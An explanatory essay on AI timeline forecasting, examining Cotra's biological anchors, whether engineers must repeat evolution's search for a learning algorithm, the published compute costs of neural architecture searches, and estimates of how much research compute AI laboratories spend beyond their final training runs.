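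Evolution also seems to have given newborns expectations about faces and solid objects, and it gave brains many specialised parts. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) that evolution would have added such features even if a simple learner could do without them. He reasons that a bigger brain uses more energy and makes birth harder, and a longer childhood exposes the young to predators for longer, so instincts that shorten learning are useful. A brain with no built-in preferences might also be very capable and still not care about reproducing. Much of the brain's complexity may therefore serve to give animals motives that favour reproduction, which an engineer would not want to copy.

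Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, gives this a mathematical form. Grimmer is a philosopher at Yale who wants to use neural networks to study how the human mind evolved. In his model a child faces a series of tasks, and each failure carries some chance of death. The chance of reaching adulthood is the product of the chances of surviving each task, so its logarithm is a sum:

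log(fitness) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N

Early tasks count as much as late ones. A species can do better on the early tasks if its young are born with the right skills or learn very fast, and selection favours whichever change helps more given the species' current traits.

In this model, evolution rewards fast learning because slow learners die young, whereas a slow learner in a data centre only takes more compute to train. Evolution was therefore solving a harder problem, so the fact that it found a learning algorithm is weaker evidence than it seems that engineers must find an equally good one.

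Readers of Cotra's later work have argued about how much the brain's built-in part matters. One compared a newborn's brain to a pretrained network, which would mean that what the child already knows reflects a great deal of evolution's computation. Another replied that the genome holds far less information than a brain learns, and that more data can make up for a poor starting point. If the second reader is right, engineers who lack evolution's starting point will need more training compute instead of more search.

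### The precedent of flight

In his essay, Kokotajlo argues that people can do without evolution's search. He imagines two characters, Shorty and Longs, having the same argument about AI today and about flying machines in the late 1800s. Shorty expects human-level AI within a few years of computers being able to train a brain-sized network for as long as a human lifetime. In the 1800s version, he expects flying machines within a few years of engines matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Longs replies that nobody understands how birds soar or steer, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce them. He thinks engineers might have to breed flying machines too, altering the blueprints after each generation of crashes.

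Shorty was right about flight. Kokotajlo had an assistant collect the power and weight of historical engines, and their power-to-weight ratio reached that of bird muscle at about the time the Wright brothers flew. People then still didn't understand basic facts about how birds fly. He concludes that engine power determined the decade of the first flight, and that insight and experiment determined who made it.

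He explains that a better engine makes the design problem easier. With engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, a crude craft with a few propellers would fly, and nobody would need the Wright brothers' insights. He adds that a stronger engine increases the number of designs that work, so people are more likely to think of one, but it doesn't make a bad design work. He expects a larger network and longer training to do the same for AI. On this view, a developer avoids most of the search by using somewhat more compute for training.

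One weakness of the analogy with flight is that a brain's learning rule is much harder to observe than a wing. The inventors of the airplane borrowed evolution's result without repeating its search. *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* recounts that the Wright brothers studied birds, developed simple models of lift, tested them in wind tunnels and built new gliders from what they learned. AI researchers get less help from nature's example because the learning rule they would need to study is spread over 1e14 synapses.

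The Wrights could also test a wing shape quickly in a wind tunnel, whereas a learning algorithm has to do some learning before anyone can judge it. Tests on small models can partly substitute for a wind tunnel. OpenAI, for example, predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. Such tests are useful only if the small model's behavior is a guide to the large one's.

The choice of power-to-weight ratio as the quantity to watch may also depend on hindsight. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will travel through space. He notices that the Moon does it, measures the Moon, and predicts spaceships for the year when shipbuilders can make a ship that big. Bird muscle turned out to be a useful comparison and the Moon would not have been, but the difference is much easier to see afterwards. Kokotajlo says he guessed the right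 variable before he saw the data, but he already knew when flight had happened.

He calls flight weak evidence and would like someone to check whether it is typical. Cotra gave a few more examples in her interview with Filan. Eyes are smaller than cameras, capture more detail and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves, but they take far more energy to make. Filan was puzzled that nature could beat intelligent designers, and Cotra answered that people have had only about a century to improve cameras, with a tiny fraction of humanity working on them.

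People invented the camera and the solar panel without rerunning evolution. Such technologies tend to be worse than their biological counterparts by some orders of magnitude, but that gap is much smaller than the thirteen to seventeen orders of magnitude between the evolution and lifetime anchors. However, a list of successful technologies leaves out whatever people have failed to copy, such as a cell that repairs and reproduces itself, and intelligence may turn out to be similarly hard to copy.

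### How fast hand-written methods learn

Byrnes points out that people have written every well-known learning algorithm, but Cotra was unimpressed by how well those algorithms learn. AlphaStar needed roughly 100,000 times as much practice as a professional StarCraft player. GPT-3 had done about 3,000 years' worth of reading and had seen far more about almost any topic than a person has, but it was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically better at learning from each example.

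She thought this mattered because of how much a transformative model has to do. A model that someone trained in 2020 would have had to double the world economy by about 2024. Cotra saw two broad ways to do that:

- The model replaces workers across much of the economy, and so has to learn unfamiliar jobs about as quickly as they do.
- The model speeds up research on some powerful technology by much more than ten times, and so has to learn about a new field largely by itself, because human researchers can't keep up.

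Both require a model that learns new things about as efficiently as a person, which is why she expected developers to need meta-learning with slow feedback. Her long-horizon estimate for that, 1e38 FLOP, is a thousandth of evolution's total, so she was arguing that developers would need to do only part of the search.

Grimmer has a different reason to distrust hand-written algorithms. He cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argues in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use more compute eventually beat methods that build in human expertise. Grimmer thinks engineers who write the learning rule by hand are repeating the mistake of earlier researchers who wrote grammar rules by hand. He would rather let an outer loop find the rule. He also derives that, under mutation and selection, a single line of descent behaves like noisy gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness. If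 so, engineers could follow the gradient without simulating entire populations, and the outer loop might need less compute than evolution did.

Sutton's lesson is about which methods win in the long run, though, while a forecaster wants to know which method will be good enough first. Hand-written gradient descent could be worse than an evolved learner and still become good enough sooner.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would be extremely dangerous, thinks that forecasts like Cotra's tell us very little. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) opens with an imaginary conversation in 1988, when Hans Moravec was projecting strong AI for about 2010. According to *Bio Anchors*, a page on a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky reluctantly makes one suggestion about how to count compute. He thinks Moravec's mistake was to ignore training, and that the right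 figure for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. Evolution finds good designs by blind chance, while a child's mind tries to learn as much as it can from each experience. He expects new paradigms in AI to make training less like evolution and more like childhood, so he thinks Cotra's method probably gives dates that are too late.

Cotra also puts most of her probability between the compute used in a human lifetime and the compute used by evolution, so the two disagree less about the range than about how AI will move through it. He expects new ideas to change what kind of process training is, and her model, in which the compute requirement halves steadily, doesn't describe that well.

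### Whether slow learners are good enough

Kokotajlo doesn't dispute that people learn from less data than AI systems, but he questions whether this matters. Aeroplanes work even though a bird that wasted as much energy would soon starve. He argues that anyone who points to an impressive property of the brain has to show both that powerful AI needs it and that researchers won't get it soon after they have enough compute.

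He then builds a version of Cotra's argument that tries to show both. Call-centre work and truck driving have plenty of data, but those jobs won't transform the world. Running a company or leading an army might, but a slow learner would make damaging mistakes in those jobs, or find that the world had changed before it had learned enough. Larger networks do learn more from each example, but if the trend holds, networks a few orders of magnitude larger will still learn much less per example than people do. A search for a better learner with only that much extra compute would be tiny compared with evolution's.

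Kokotajlo called this a good argument but didn't accept it. He hadn't checked its claims, and some seemed false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as convincingly that a flying machine needs a bird's energy efficiency or its control in the air. The efficiency proved unnecessary, and control was easier than it looked.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave up part of the argument. She had seen little evidence that long-horizon meta-learning was needing less compute, or that hand-written methods were reaching human efficiency. But she had changed her mind about what the first transformative model must do. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine learning research and engineering, because faster AI research would soon lead to systems that could do the rest. A slow learner could do this if it had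 enough examples of the work, and there are many sources: public code, companies' private code, recordings of engineers' keystrokes, and exercises generated by slightly smaller models. She still expected models to learn new skills efficiently one day, perhaps because somebody writes a better algorithm, but only after the slow learners had sped up the research.

This makes the substitution argument much easier to defend, because people now only have to find a learning algorithm good enough to help with the next round of research, rather than one as good as the brain's. How much that help is worth is a separate problem.

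A reader replying to her update gave another reason to think that machines can get by with learning slowly. An animal that needed twice as much experience would have to live twice as long or take in information twice as fast, so evolution had to economise on data and put more resources into brains. For a developer, extra text is relatively cheap. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that developers had been using too little data for the size of their models, and the reader inferred that a network much smaller than a brain might match it by training on more. Another reader objected that this overlooks the purpose of intelligence, because if two systems have the same skills today, the one that learns faster will do better at whatever comes next.

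### Learning from fewer examples since 2020

Whether models have caught up with people in data efficiency depends on whether one counts their training data. Starting from random weights, they haven't, since they still train on thousands of lifetimes of text. Once trained, though, a model can learn many tasks from a few examples in its context.

Cotra doubted in 2022 that this was the kind of learning she had in mind. A model shown two English sentences with their French translations can translate a third, but any bilingual person could do the same almost at once. The model has already learned both languages and only has to work out what the user wants. She also discounted EfficientZero, which some people cited as proof that machines could learn video games from as little play as a person needs. It took about two hours per game to learn facts such as "the paddle moves left to right", which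 she thought a person would grasp in 15 to 60 seconds.

One of her readers found this unfair because the person in the comparison has spent years watching things move and collide. For translation, the reader proposed testing a toddler who speaks a different language with each parent and has never heard them talk to each other. The complaint is reasonable, because comparing an experienced adult with an untrained network exaggerates the gap. The adult should be compared with a pretrained model, and a newborn with a randomly initialized one.

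Cotra named two results that would change her mind: a model that trains on several video games and then plays an unfamiliar one decently after a few hours, and a model that performs well on language after training on no more words than a person encounters in a lifetime. The language test counts all training from random weights, while the game test counts only the hours spent on the new game. A model could therefore pass the game test and still be thousands of times less efficient at learning than a child overall.

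In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue comparing their forecasts, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil all said they would expect powerful AI substantially sooner if a model trained on one genre of video game could very quickly learn another. This mattered most to Erdil, who thought that lasting weaknesses of this kind might keep AI from fully automating its own development. Cotra thought that direct training on AI research could get around them.

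The best evidence since 2020 that human ideas can replace evolutionary search comes from reasoning training. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and gradient descent reinforces the sequences that end in a correct answer. Cotra suggested a similar method in 2020, which would break long decisions into short reasoning steps and then also train the model to produce the final decision directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero had already done this with board games, training a network to imitate the moves selected by searching many moves ahead. Developers arrived at reasoning training without simulating thousands of lifetimes, but it works best where a computer can check the answer, and it uses a very large number of attempts.

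In late 2025, developers were still adding skills to models one at a time. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, in which models learn to navigate a web browser or use Excel to write financial models. Patel argues that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do. The training is some evidence of what the laboratories expected, but it doesn't measure what models can do. A company might reasonably train a skill in advance because its customers want it now.

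In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra discusses a similar point with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. He thinks AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only inside real organisations doing real tasks, which limits how fast they can improve. She asks what would follow if models learned how to learn in games, code and other simulated settings, where data is easy to collect, and the ability carried over to other settings. If it does, human research will have produced a general learner without copying the brain or evolution.

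### Text written by evolved minds

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and that text already contains part of what evolution's search produced. A developer may therefore be able to leave out the search without having found a substitute for it.

Another reader, replying to Cotra's update, gives rough estimates for this. A person takes in about a million bits a second through the senses, or 1e15 bits over a billion seconds, and perhaps 1e10 bits of language. All the people who have ever lived have together taken in about 1e26 bits, and the written record condenses the useful part of that into about 1e12 bits. That last figure is too low, since Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would exceed it at a single bit each. But even if it were a thousand times larger, the text would be a hundred billion times smaller than the experience behind it. The reader also cites Helen Keller, who lost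 her sight and hearing as a small child and still became a writer, as a sign that rich sensory data matters less to abstract thought than one might expect.

Grimmer calculates that if each person in one line of descent heard 20,000 words a day, the line would have heard 730 billion words since modern human behavior began about 100,000 years ago. That is in the same range as GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. He takes this to mean that engineers already use about as much language as a human lineage has heard, but in a single training run. He would spread it over many runs and keep only what gives the next learner a better start, so that each learner could then manage with as little language as a child hears.

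The two totals are close, but the feedback is very different. At 25 years per generation, 100,000 years is 4,000 generations, so natural selection acted on the line of descent about 4,000 times, or once per 180 million words. A language model gets a correction for every token. This may partly explain why engineers can get so much out of an amount of text that would have given evolution very little information.

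How much of evolution's work the text carries over will vary by subject. Cotra remarks that code shows most of the reasoning behind it, while a paper on a biology experiment leaves out much of the thinking and trial and error that led to it. The text is also a poor guide to skills people rarely write about, such as balance or reading a face. For these, a developer needs another source of data or a better learner, and the full argument about evolution's search applies again.

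The human-data reply therefore supports leaving evolution's search out of the estimate for anything that people have written about at length. It doesn't support the premise that people can invent a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, because text would help a poor algorithm too.

### A scale from 0 to 1

Cotra told Filan that the anchors range from writing down the algorithm by which a baby develops to redoing all of evolution's work to find that algorithm, and that the genome anchor is conceptually about halfway between. Kokotajlo describes the same range in terms of how much "special sauce" researchers need besides size and training time.

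This can be turned into a number, s, which is 0 if a project has to pay for all of evolution's search and 1 if it pays for none. With Cotra's adjusted medians for the evolution and lifetime anchors as the two ends, the requirement is

C = 10^(41 − 13s) FLOP

The scale for s has to be logarithmic. Even the long-horizon anchor, at 1e38 FLOP, requires 99.9% less compute than evolution, so a linear scale would squeeze the other anchors into the last 0.1%. On the logarithmic scale, each increase of 0.1 in s reduces the compute requirement by a factor of 20. The long-horizon anchor has an s of only 0.23, and Cotra's other anchors come out at about 0.5 for the medium horizon, 0.6 for the genome and 0.8 for the short horizon.

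Only Cotra gave enough figures for a direct calculation, so most of the placings below are inferences from what each person wrote.

| Author | Place on the scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lin | No fixed place, and possibly below 0 | Even evolution's compute is not enough unless people can first describe a set of designs that contains an AGI |
| Cotra, 2020 | About 0.5, with some probability on every value | People can improve on natural selection, but hand-written methods learn too slowly, so some evolution-like training remains |
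| Grimmer | About 0.6, if his method costs as much as the genome anchor | Engineers should keep the outer loop but follow gradients instead of breeding populations |
| Yudkowsky | Between 0 and 1, and rising | New paradigms make training less like blind search and more like a childhood |
| Cotra, 2022 | Towards 0.8 | The first transformative models may not need to learn efficiently, so short-horizon training may be enough |
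| Kokotajlo | 0.8 to 1 | Extra size and training time make up for missing ideas, as powerful engines did for flight |
| Byrnes | About 0.9 | People write the learning algorithm, and tuning it takes 10 to 100 full-sized runs |

Lin's objection doesn't fit the scale well because it is about knowledge that no amount of compute can supply. If researchers do find a good set of designs to search, finding it will account for most of the compute saved.

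Cotra's 2020 position and Byrnes's are 0.4 apart, a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. Byrnes expects people to write a learner that works as well as the brain's, while Cotra thought they would have to find one through training. Her later position is much closer to his, but because she decided that the first transformative models would not need such a learner.

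## What automated search for architectures and algorithms has cost

Byrnes had no data behind his guess of 10 to 100 full-sized tuning runs, but some data exist for a narrower kind of search. Since 2016, researchers have used neural architecture search to automate parts of the design work, and they have often published how many processors they used and for how long.

The method is a loop:

1. A program proposes a design for a neural network.
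2. A computer trains a network of that design, usually a small version on a small stand-in task.
3. The computer scores the trained network on data that were not part of its training.
4. The program uses the score to choose the next designs, and the loop starts again.

Several of the best-known searches evaluated between 12,000 and 25,000 candidates. Since 2016, researchers have reduced the compute a search needs mostly by making each trial smaller.

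### Thousands of small networks

The method became popular after Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small network, the controller, to design image classifiers through a series of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer. They trained each design for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, and used its accuracy as the controller's reward in reinforcement learning. They tried 12,800 designs, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) reports that the search took three to four weeks, which is 16,800 to 22,400 GPU-days.

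The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, against 3.74% for a similar human design. Another human design, using a technique that Zoph and Le had left out of their search, reached 3.46%. Zoph and Le also did some of the design by hand. They chose where to put two of the layers, and at the end they added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error from 4.47% to 3.65%.

In the next searches, the computer designed only a small building block, and researchers stacked copies of it to make a whole network. Zoph and Vasudevan (2017) produced NASNet this way in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. On ImageNet, a much larger set of images, NASNet was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human design and needed 28% less compute per image. The search took 450 GPUs three to four days, according to *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture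 in Four GPU Hours* (2019).

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) replaced the controller with an evolving population of designs. The search began with 100 random designs. At each step it picked 25 at random, copied the most accurate one with a random change, trained the copy, and deleted the oldest design in the population. It went through 20,000 designs in about seven days on 450 GPUs, or about 3,150 GPU-days. The best design, AmoebaNet-A, matched NASNet at the same size (82.8% accuracy on ImageNet against 82.7%). A version five times as large set a record of 83.9%, while the best human design in the comparison reached 81.5%.

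### Shared weights and random search

In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) noticed that every candidate in an architecture search is part of one large network containing all the options. A candidate can therefore reuse weights trained for earlier candidates instead of starting from random ones, and only the winner has to be trained from scratch.

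This made searches far smaller. DARTS, a later method that also avoids training each candidate separately, needs one GPU for one day. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* reports an ImageNet error of 26.9% for DARTS, compared with 26.0% for a small NASNet and 25.5% for a small AmoebaNet-A. The 3,000-fold cut in search compute thus raised the error by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

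*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing weights keeps any single design from reaching its best performance, so the scores may rank designs wrongly. It also cites *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019), which found that designs from the leading weight-sharing methods performed about as well as designs from random search. Li and Talwalkar also found that none of the published searches they checked was exactly reproducible, and that most of the papers reported only the best design, presumably from a single run.

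Random search did worse when each candidate was trained separately. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each. Random search came last, although they thought it might catch up if run for a very long time.

Random search can come close because the designers of these search spaces admitted only components they knew to be useful, so most combinations make a decent network. None of the GPU-day figures include the experiments that showed which components were useful.

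### Improving the Transformer

In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), So, Le and Liang tried to improve on the Transformer, the architecture that people designed in 2017 and most language models use. According to Google's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (2019), they saved compute by filling the starting population with copies of the Transformer instead of random designs, and by ending the training of weak candidates early.

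*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021) reports that one architecture search used 200 of Google's TPU v2 chips for 6.8 days, or 2.91e21 FLOP. The winning design matched a larger Transformer at English-to-German translation and took 1.03e19 FLOP to train, compared with 1.61e19 for the larger model. An outside team had earlier overestimated the search's energy use about 19-fold because it assumed that every candidate was full-sized, when the search had used small stand-ins.

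The improvement did not carry over to web text, where *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) found that the Evolved Transformer needed 2% to 12% more compute than the plain Transformer to reach the same quality. The original search by So, Le and Liang had compared candidates after a fixed number of training steps, which favours designs that learn a lot from each step even if every step is slow.

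"Primer: Searching for Efficient Transformers for Language Modeling" describes a search for the design that predicted text best within a training budget of 24 hours on one TPU v2. The search rearranged basic mathematical operations instead of ready-made blocks. It began with copies of the Transformer because 78% of random programs of the same length broke down within five minutes of training. Stopping weak candidates early and using seven hours of training as a good enough guide to 24 cut the compute about 21-fold, to an average of 1.1 hours per trial. The whole search ran about 25,000 trials and used 1,146 TPU-days, or 2.14e21 FLOP.

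Most of Primer's advantage came from two small changes, squaring the output of one standard function and adding a simple filter to the attention mechanism. A Primer model with 1.9 billion parameters needed a third of the Transformer's training compute. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that Primer is 4.2 times as fast as the Transformer, but the measured range runs from about 1.7 to 4.2. Primer saved about half the compute when compared with a Transformer that already included several improvements by human researchers.

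### Searching for algorithms

All these candidates learned by gradient descent, which people designed. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search for the learning algorithm itself. The search started from empty programs, changed them at random, kept those that did best on small tasks, and arrived at neural networks that learn by gradient descent. But the researchers had used neural networks to label the data in that experiment, so a neural network was the natural solution. When they started from an existing algorithm, the search added versions of tricks that people already used, such as lowering the learning rate during training.

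In 2025, Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* a reinforcement-learning rule they found through meta-learning, in which an outer loop improves the rule agents use to learn. Byrnes had expected people to keep writing such rules by hand. However, one update rule is a much smaller target than a brain's whole learning algorithm.

Google's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, searches for many kinds of programs. It keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to modify some of the better ones, and automatically tests each result (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Its uses include data centre scheduling, circuit design and faster routines for multiplying matrices (*Towards Scientific Intelligence*, 2025).

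The matrix routines matter most here because neural network training consists largely of matrix multiplication. A faster routine saves processor time on every later run, and even a slight improvement can save a lot. For a run the size of Grok 4's, 1% is 5e24 FLOP, more than 2,000 times the compute of the Primer search. Candidate routines can also be tested by timing them, without a training run.

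AlphaEvolve's search compute is hard to compare with the earlier figures because a language model makes the changes. Random changes to a program usually break it, while a model trained on code can propose sensible ones. Training such a model takes a lot of compute. GPT-4's final training run, for example, used about 10,000 times as much as the Primer search. The developer would have trained the language model anyway, so a forecaster might reasonably count only the compute used to run it during the search. *CodeEvolve* (2025) notes that such systems typically rely on very large proprietary models and a lot of compute, and presents an open-source alternative that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

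AlphaEvolve also needs a good deal of human work. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer has to supply expert instructions, a starting program and the test that scores each candidate. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using the system, reports that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. AI agents that take on whole research projects might do some of this work, which would change how much researcher time is needed as well as how much compute.

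### Search compute per training run

A forecaster can compare these searches with evolution by dividing the search compute by the compute for training the winner once. This ratio, R, is also the number of candidates, N, times c, the compute for trying one candidate as a fraction of the winner's training compute:

R = S / T = N × c

For the Evolved Transformer, R is 2.91e21 / 1.03e19, or about 280. For Primer, the search ran 25,000 trials of 1.1 hours each, and a full run on the same task took 24 hours, so R is 25,000 × 1.1 / 24, or about 1,150.

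The calculation for AmoebaNet-A is rougher. The version that Real and colleagues trained in full on CIFAR-10 went through the data 600 times, compared with 25 in a search trial. It also had about twice as many layers and a third more filters per layer, which raises the compute per layer about 1.8-fold. One full run therefore used about as much compute as 85 trials, so R is 20,000 / 85, or about 230.

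| Search | Winner's training run | N | c | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, with Cotra's figures | One human lifetime | 1e31 | 1e-14 | 1e17 |
| AmoebaNet-A | CIFAR-10 classifier | 20,000 | 0.012 | 230 |
| Evolved Transformer | Translation model | – | – | 280 |
| Evolved Transformer | Meena, a Google chatbot | – | – | 0.03 |
| Primer | Text prediction, 24 hours on one chip | 25,000 | 0.046 | 1,150 |
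| Primer | Language model with 1.9 billion parameters | 25,000 | 9e-6 | 0.2 |

R depends heavily on which training run is in the denominator. Primer's R falls from 1,150 to 0.2 when the winning architecture is trained as a large language model, because the search compute stays the same while the final run grows. Patterson and colleagues would go further and divide the search compute among all the models that use the result, which raises a separate dispute about how to allocate shared compute.

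R also depends on the search method. *SNAS* (2018) reports 1,800 GPU-days for the NASNet search and 12 GPU-days for training its own network on ImageNet. NASNet is similar in size to the SNAS network, so its R was about 150. A one-day search like DARTS has an R of about 0.1. The GPUs may have differed, so both values are approximate. Patterson and colleagues also cite a 2021 search that used about as much compute as its final training run.

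### The gap to evolution

Evolution's ratio is fourteen orders of magnitude above the highest in the table for an engineered search because evolution ran about 1e27 times as many trials. Those trials were far smaller, relative to the winner, than any in machine learning, since a worm's life takes about 1e-14 of the compute of a human childhood.

There are good reasons to doubt that these ratios would apply to an engineered search for a transformative model, but if they did, Byrnes's view would hold up fairly well. With Cotra's lifetime median of 1e28 FLOP for the final run, an R of 1,150 brings the total for one model to about 1e31, her median for the short-horizon neural network. An R of 0.2 adds only 20%.

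People chose the search spaces, and a search can't find designs outside its space. Apart from changes in layer size, none of Primer's modifications was possible in the space that So, Le and Liang used two years earlier. Lin's objection that nobody knows which set of designs contains an AGI applies here on a small scale. Both searches also started from the Transformer, and S leaves out the compute people used to develop the Transformer.

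Testing candidates on small stand-in tasks keeps c low, but good results don't always carry over to other tasks. Designs found on CIFAR-10 did well on ImageNet, while the Evolved Transformer's advantage in translation disappeared on web text. Nobody has a one-hour test of whether a model will be able to learn a new trade over several months. If every candidate had to train in full, c would be 1, and 25,000 candidates at 1e28 FLOP each would take 2.5e32 FLOP. This restates Byrnes's argument about feedback in terms of compute.

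The gains are also modest compared with what evolution achieved. Llama 3.1 trained on about 5,000 lifetimes of reading. If each search tripled learning efficiency and the gains multiplied, about eight successive searches would reduce that to one lifetime. Primer's smaller advantage over an improved Transformer suggests that gains from search often overlap with improvements people have already found. The ratios measure the compute needed to refine a design that works, and finding a new kind of learner could take far more.

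The published figures leave out some of the compute used for search. Real and colleagues ran evolution five times and kept the best design, so counting all five runs raises AmoebaNet-A's R to about 1,200. They had also tried five settings for the evolutionary algorithm beforehand. A search that finds nothing better than the existing design is less likely to be published. Patterson and colleagues had no figures for how much compute manual architecture search uses, because they found that researchers rarely report all the compute used to develop a model.

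## How much compute laboratories spend on research rather than final training

Since 2024, leaked investor documents, stock-exchange filings and one non-profit laboratory's records have allowed some estimates of how much compute AI developers use on ordinary experiments. A single number, the multiplier, expresses them all:

M = total development compute / final-run compute

If a laboratory uses four units of compute on research for every unit in its final training run, then M, the ratio of total compute to final-run compute, is 5, and the final run's share is 1/M, or 20%. If all the research counts as search, M equals R + 1, where R is the ratio of search compute to training compute.

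### What falls under research compute

Research compute covers everything a laboratory uses to develop a model apart from the run that produces the released version. Besides failed runs and the generation of synthetic data, it includes:

- Scaling tests train small models to predict how a large one will behave. Some are rehearsals for the final run, which developers call derisking runs.
- Ablations remove or change one part of a design and train the model again, to find out how much that part mattered.

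- Unreleased models may go through a complete training run and still never reach the public.

Some of this compute counts as training under the reuse test, but published figures rarely separate it out, so the multipliers below include all of it as research.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is unusually open about the final run of a leading Chinese model, which took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report says this excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, but gives no figure for either. The total also omits the training of DeepSeek's R1 models, which were used to give V3 reasoning ability. The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for post-training (the stages after pretraining) are far too few to include it. The $5.6 million is therefore an estimate of T and cannot be used to calculate a multiplier.

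Companies have little reason to publish more about how they divide their compute. A breakdown would show rivals how much exploration a result took, and the line between research and training depends partly on how a company classifies its runs.

### OpenAI in 2024

The most influential estimate concerns OpenAI. In September 2024 the company gave investors documents that journalists later saw. They reported that OpenAI's compute for the year would cost $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years, and so estimated that OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes research from training, so Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

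It then estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released from spring 2024 to March 2025 cost roughly $500 million at cloud prices. The more exact share is 9.6%, which makes M about 10.4.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of this total. Epoch AI assumed that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about $390 million. The lowest inputs give $130 million, and the highest give $1.2 billion. Even the highest figure is about a quarter of the $5 billion.

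The two-year assumption matters less. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years, R&D would come to $6 billion and the final runs' share would be 8%. If the $1 billion was the whole year's research compute, the share would be 12%. The investor documents also used projections for the last quarter of 2024, but Epoch AI finds the totals consistent with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its reported losses.

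The multiplier may have risen since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI projected spending about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but even if it had cost as much, it would be only about 4% of that total. Final runs for OpenAI's other models that year would raise the share.

### Two companies that went public

MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI, compared those amounts with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs. MiniMax spent $141 million over a year and Z.ai $216 million. Final runs made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, so M was about 4.4 and 8.1 respectively.

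The filings are in dollars, while Epoch AI's database lists each model's training compute in FLOP. To convert FLOP to dollars, Denain and Wu divided the FLOP by the number a chip performs in an hour and multiplied by the hourly price. The H800 has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s, and they assumed that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of it. At 25% and $2 an hour, 1e24 FLOP takes 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Across their assumed ranges for utilization and price, the cost runs from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

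The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because it uses chips less efficiently. The article's main text says the chips run at 5% to 20% of peak speed, but its appendix says 1% to 10%. The difference could matter for models with a lot of reasoning training.

MiniMax's result also depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out all Hailuo models reduces the final runs' share to 12.2% (interval 6.4% to 23.5%). They treat this as a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. For Z.ai, the disclosed amount covers only fees to outside cloud providers. If the company also did research on its own machines, the final runs' true share is lower than 12.3%.

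### Measurements from open models

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its Olmo language models along with much of the record of how it made them. Its researchers have measured development compute directly.

Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, logged the power use of one server in each run and multiplied it by the number of servers. The models had up to 13 billion parameters. Development took 813 runs and 459 megawatt-hours, compared with 913 megawatt-hours for the final runs, so M was 1.5. Development used 680,000 of the 1.65 million GPU-hours, which gives an M of 1.7. The 913 megawatt-hours include 84 for models that the laboratory trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those as development would raise the energy-based M to 1.7 as well.

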